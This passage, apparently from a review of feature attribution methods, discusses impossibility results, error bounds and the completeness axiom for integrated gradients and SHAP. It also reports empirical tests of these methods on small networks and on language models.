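| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output as x rises from 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
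| max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | rises |
| max(x, 2 − 3x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | rises |

The first three models have the same attribution, but raising x from 1 raises the output of the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The last two models are identical to the first for x between 0.5 and 1.5, but their attributions are 0 and −1. The attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which the model's behaviour near the input does not determine.

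Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They call a method linear if, for a model of the form f1(x1) + … + fn(xn), the attribution of feature j depends only on f_j. Linearity and dummy, as defined earlier, together imply this. As the section on baselines explained, completeness then leaves only one possible attribution for feature j:

f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X'_j)]

where X' is the baseline, which may be random.

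The user wants to know how the output changes as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. By the theorem, for any behaviour within that interval and any number φ, some model has that behaviour and an attribution of φ for feature j. To construct it, one extends the chosen behaviour outside the interval with straight lines, choosing their slope so that the average output over the baselines equals f_j(x_j) − φ. This requires that the baseline sometimes falls outside the interval and that the model class includes such functions, as ReLU networks do.

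Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attributions whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. The rule may involve chance, so let r be the probability that it answers "lowers". By the construction, some rising model and some falling model have the same attributions, so r is the same for both. The rule is right with probability 1 − r on the rising model and r on the falling model. Its worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

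The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have the properties in question. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as a proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a linear summary cannot capture a highly nonlinear model, but the models in the table are not highly nonlinear, since none has more than one kink. The paper also proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that attribute outputs to groups of features.

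Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the danger with an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either uses a criterion or does not, but the inference is still unsafe. For F = x1 − 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second. Its baseline Shapley value is 0, but removing it changes the output from −1 to 0.

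### Questions that escape the theorem

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, for models of the form a·xⁿ − x at the input 1, where a has a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of these models. Their proof assumes that the baselines average zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. For n = 2, with baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 equally likely, the signs disagree for about 31% of the models. With a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated conditions, they disagree for only 2%.

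Some questions have reliable answers:

- **Linear models.** The attribution is the coefficient times the displacement x_i − x'_i, so dividing by the displacement gives the slope.
- **Very small changes.** The gradient shows how the output responds to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even here, because they also depend on what happens near the baseline.
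- **Replacing the whole input by the baseline.** By completeness, the attributions add up to the effect. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each attribution is also the effect of replacing that feature alone.

Integrated gradients was designed to describe the comparison in the last case. Its attributions become unreliable when a user interprets them as describing a different change.

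For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. A Lipschitz model's output can change only by a limited amount between nearby inputs, so enough random samples will detect any sizeable effect. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

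### Experiments on small networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tables of data, such as credit applications and chemical measurements of wine, and on three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much.

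Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing on almost every dataset and both questions. Plain gradients and two other methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data. On image data, every method was close to guessing. Completeness cannot explain the failure on images, since plain gradients do not satisfy it.

The test for the first question puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because it treats a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. For the model 2x with baseline 0 and input −1, the attribution is −2, although raising x raises the output. The features in the tables were rescaled to have an average of zero, so with an all-zero baseline, features below their average have a negative displacement, which reverses the sign of the attribution. Even for a linear model, the test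 would be right only about half the time. SHAP has the same problem, because its baselines come from the training data. Setting each feature's baseline to its minimum avoids this, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that this generally did better than zeros, though often still close to chance. The test would have been fairer if each attribution had been divided by the displacement.

### Are all complete and linear methods close to the gradient?

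Taimeskhanov and Garreau raise a different criticism, arguing that the axioms of completeness, dummy and linearity force every method that satisfies them towards gradient times displacement. This multiplies the slope for each input, taken at one point, by that input's change x_i − x'_i. If so, such methods might share the weaknesses of gradient times input, which can behave like an edge detector on images.

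Their argument chooses a point x0 and splits a smooth F into its linear approximation at x0 and a remainder. The three axioms determine the attributions of the linear part, which are the slopes at x0 times the displacements. The remainder is small if F has little curvature. Let M be the maximum curvature, measured as the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives. To conclude that the attributions of a small remainder are also small, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that if two models differ by at most ε everywhere, their attributions differ by at most L·ε for some constant L. With d features between 0 and 1, the attributions are then within

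L · d · M / 2

of gradient times displacement.

Integrated gradients does not satisfy this assumption, so the theorem does not cover it. Adding the ripple ε·sin(k(x1 − x2)) to a model changes its output by at most ε. On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x1 − x2 is always zero, so the ripple adds nothing to the output, but its slopes in x1 and x2 are εk and −εk. The attributions change by these amounts, and k can be arbitrarily large, so no constant L works. The theorem does cover the baseline Shapley value, which averages differences between pairs of outputs and so changes by at most 2ε for each feature.

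A similar bound for integrated gradients follows directly from its formula. At time t, the slopes differ from those at the input by at most M times the remaining distance. If D is the distance between baseline and input, and m is the largest change in any single feature, averaging over the path gives a bound of

M · D · m / 2

The same reasoning gives M·D² for any average of monotone path methods. For smooth models, one can therefore replace the assumption about L with non-decreasing positivity, which leaves only those averages.

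The conclusion still holds, but it is weak for models that are far from linear. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (⅔, ⅓) and gradient times displacement gives (2, 1). The distance between them is 1.49 and the bound allows 2.29, although the output is only 1. The bound also holds when the gradient is taken at the baseline, where gradient times displacement is (0, 0). Since both (2, 1) and (0, 0) fall within the bound, it constrains the attributions only loosely.

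The bound in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem eventually excludes nothing if the theorem is extended to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, as they suggest. The bound grows with the curvature at a kink, which increases without limit as the smoothing shrinks, reaching α/4 for softplus of sharpness α. In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times displacement gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 1.

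They conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They first choose attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models from these functions. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. For the model F = x1 at (1, 1), with both features between 0 and 1, this gives 1 to x1 and ½ to x2, even though the model ignores x2. A user therefore could not rely on this version to check whether a model uses a feature.

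### Nearly equal models with different attributions

The ripple example also shows that a tiny change in a model's outputs can greatly change its attributions. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the model x1 + x2 has attributions of (1, 1). Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·(x1 − x2)) changes no output by more than 0.001, but the attributions become (11, −9). They still add up to 2, so they pass the completeness check. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out either, because it applies only to models whose outputs are identical for every input.

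This happens only when the path runs along the ripple. At the input (1, 0.9), the path crosses the ripple's crests, so the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, and the ripple changes the attribution of x1 by only 0.008. At the same input, the ripple changes gradient times displacement for x1 by 5.6. Averaging over the path therefore removes most small, rapid fluctuations, which is an advantage over using the slope at one point.

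Models can also perform equally well while giving different outputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features that play the same role in the data. For every model that relies more on the first, there is an equally accurate one that relies more on the second, so the two features' ranking reverses between the models. In simulations with SHAP, the order flipped in about half of the comparisons when the features had equal effects. The attributions may still be correct, since the models do use different features, but a ranking from one trained model is poor evidence about which feature matters in the data.

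### The dispute over completeness

Completeness comes from cost sharing, where the whole bill has to be paid, but an explanation of a network doesn't have to account for its whole output. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute their negative result partly to this axiom, because a condition on the sum of the attributions has little to do with what happens when one feature changes. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, but the two attributions have to add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1.

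Defenders reply that completeness fixes the scale of the numbers, since without it one could double every attribution and still satisfy the other axioms.

A weaker requirement, that each feature in a linear model gets its coefficient times its displacement, would also fix the scale. Measuring the drop in output when one feature returns to its baseline value meets this requirement, and it gives (1, 1) for x1·x2. Completeness also requires the method to divide joint effects among the features. This is necessary when someone has to divide a total, such as an insurance premium, but someone who wants to know what a feature does might prefer a separate number for the joint effect.

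Sarpong and Commey describe a score called infidelity that makes this dependence on purpose explicit. It compares the change in output that the attributions predict for a set of alterations with the actual change, and averages the squared error. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), where an alteration sets features to zero, the attributions with the lowest infidelity depend on the alterations one considers:

| Alterations | Best attributions |
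|---|---|
| Remove one feature | (1, 1) |
| Remove both features | any pair that adds up to 1 |
| Remove the first, the second or both, equally often | (⅔, ⅔) |

Completeness is the right requirement for the second row but not for the others. Sarpong and Commey also point out that some evaluations count completeness as a measure of faithfulness. Integrated gradients passes such a test automatically, so passing it is not evidence that its explanations are useful.

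The uniqueness theorems do not settle the dispute, because being the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms does not make integrated gradients the best answer to a user's question. As Sarpong and Commey observe, each theorem fixes the class of methods in advance, covering only those that compare an input with a baseline and return one number per feature. A better answer may take a different form. Sarpong and Commey also say that each theorem fixes the path in advance, but three of the four theorems of 2025 cover methods that use no path.

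### Tests on language models

An early test, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, checks only whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, or trains the network on random labels, to see whether the attributions change. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing both checks, along with the plain gradient and gradient times input, while guided backpropagation failed both. Passing rules out a serious defect, but it does not distinguish integrated gradients from simpler methods that violate completeness.

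Later tests check whether attributions predict the effects of changing something. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls attributions faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a chosen family of changes, and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Many tests check only the first condition.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested integrated gradients on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model. Some layers of such a model contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The choice of experts changes abruptly, so the model has jumps. The paper used all-zero embeddings as the baseline and measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, as a percentage of that change. These are the medians over 60 questions:

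| Steps | Router chooses experts at every step | Experts fixed at those for the real input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With only 20 steps, the gap in the first column was 56%, so adding steps did not reduce it steadily. Fixing the experts removes the jumps but changes the model being explained. The fixed version matches the original's output at the real input but may give a different output at the baseline, in which case its attributions add up to a different total.

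The rankings were still informative. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of attribution, the score of the generated token fell faster than with random orders in 91% of cases. Restoring tokens in that order did better than random orders in 78%. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22), so completeness was a poor guide to whether a ranking was useful. Beating a random order is a weak test, though, and the study did not compare integrated gradients with other methods.

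Nguyen argues that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover this model, because integrated gradients is not complete on it. This exception offers users little protection, because the theorem's proof requires only pairs of simple continuous models on which integrated gradients is complete. Adding models with jumps to the class does not remove those pairs, so the worst case is no better.

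The same experiments show how easily a user can misread an attribution. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. On average, the generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution and the user's question received 25%. But the question also influenced the tokens generated earlier, so these shares don't show that it mattered less to the answer. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and attributed the output to the prompt alone, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit changed the ranking about as much (correlation 0.62).

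Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the effects of direct changes inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's values as 32,768 features, few of them active at once. They trained small classifiers to use these features to identify positive film reviews, and applied attribution methods to the classifiers. Then they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's predictions shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

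The table gives the correlations for 116 features and a classifier with one hidden layer. "Size" compares the magnitudes of the attributions and the effects, and "direction" compares their signed values.

| Method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Gradient times displacement | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the first two correlations for size remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

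Two features of the design make the results for integrated gradients hard to interpret. First, the attributions explain the classifier, but the effects were measured in GPT-2, which may use different features. Second, the figures for direction use attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences, with the average of 100 training sentences as the baseline. For a linear classifier, the averaged attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's means in the two samples. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. In the linear case, the weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with direction, compared with −0.05 for the averaged attributions. The poor result for direction may therefore be due to the averaging.

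Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem and did slightly better. For the linear classifier, where integrated gradients and SHAP are identical, the attributions correlated with the effects of switching off active features at 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only word with a clear sentiment from a sentence. They then measured how often the attributions ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it had not. Integrated gradients did so 79% of the time for additions but only 51% for deletions, and guessing would give 50%. They suggest that deletion spreads its effect over many features. The method's blind spot may also contribute. A feature that the deletion switches off has a value of zero, which is close to the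 average for features that are rarely active, so its attribution is small.

Other tests of gradient-based rankings have given mixed results. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models on four English datasets, comparing rankings from gradients with rankings from attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier token. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method, deleting the top-ranked words did worse than deleting random ones. Most of these cases involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. On one dataset, the paper also compared the rankings with explanations written by people. It found no correlation between how well a ranking matched those explanations and how well it predicted the model's behaviour, so a ranking that looks sensible may be no more faithful than one that does not.

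The clearest evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers decide which inputs matter. In the genetic simulations described earlier, integrated gradients identified the relevant variants much better when they acted independently than when they interacted. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when one input influences another. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the inputs along fixed straight lines, so it cannot credit a gene for effects that reach the output through other genes. The paper's variant can, but only if the user already knows which inputs influence which. On a synthetic benchmark, it matched the true causal effects better than the methods it was compared with, and it used a fraction of the computation of a Shapley method that relies on the same kind of causal information. It also did best at identifying the genes that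 drive a cell's response, in both simulated and real data.
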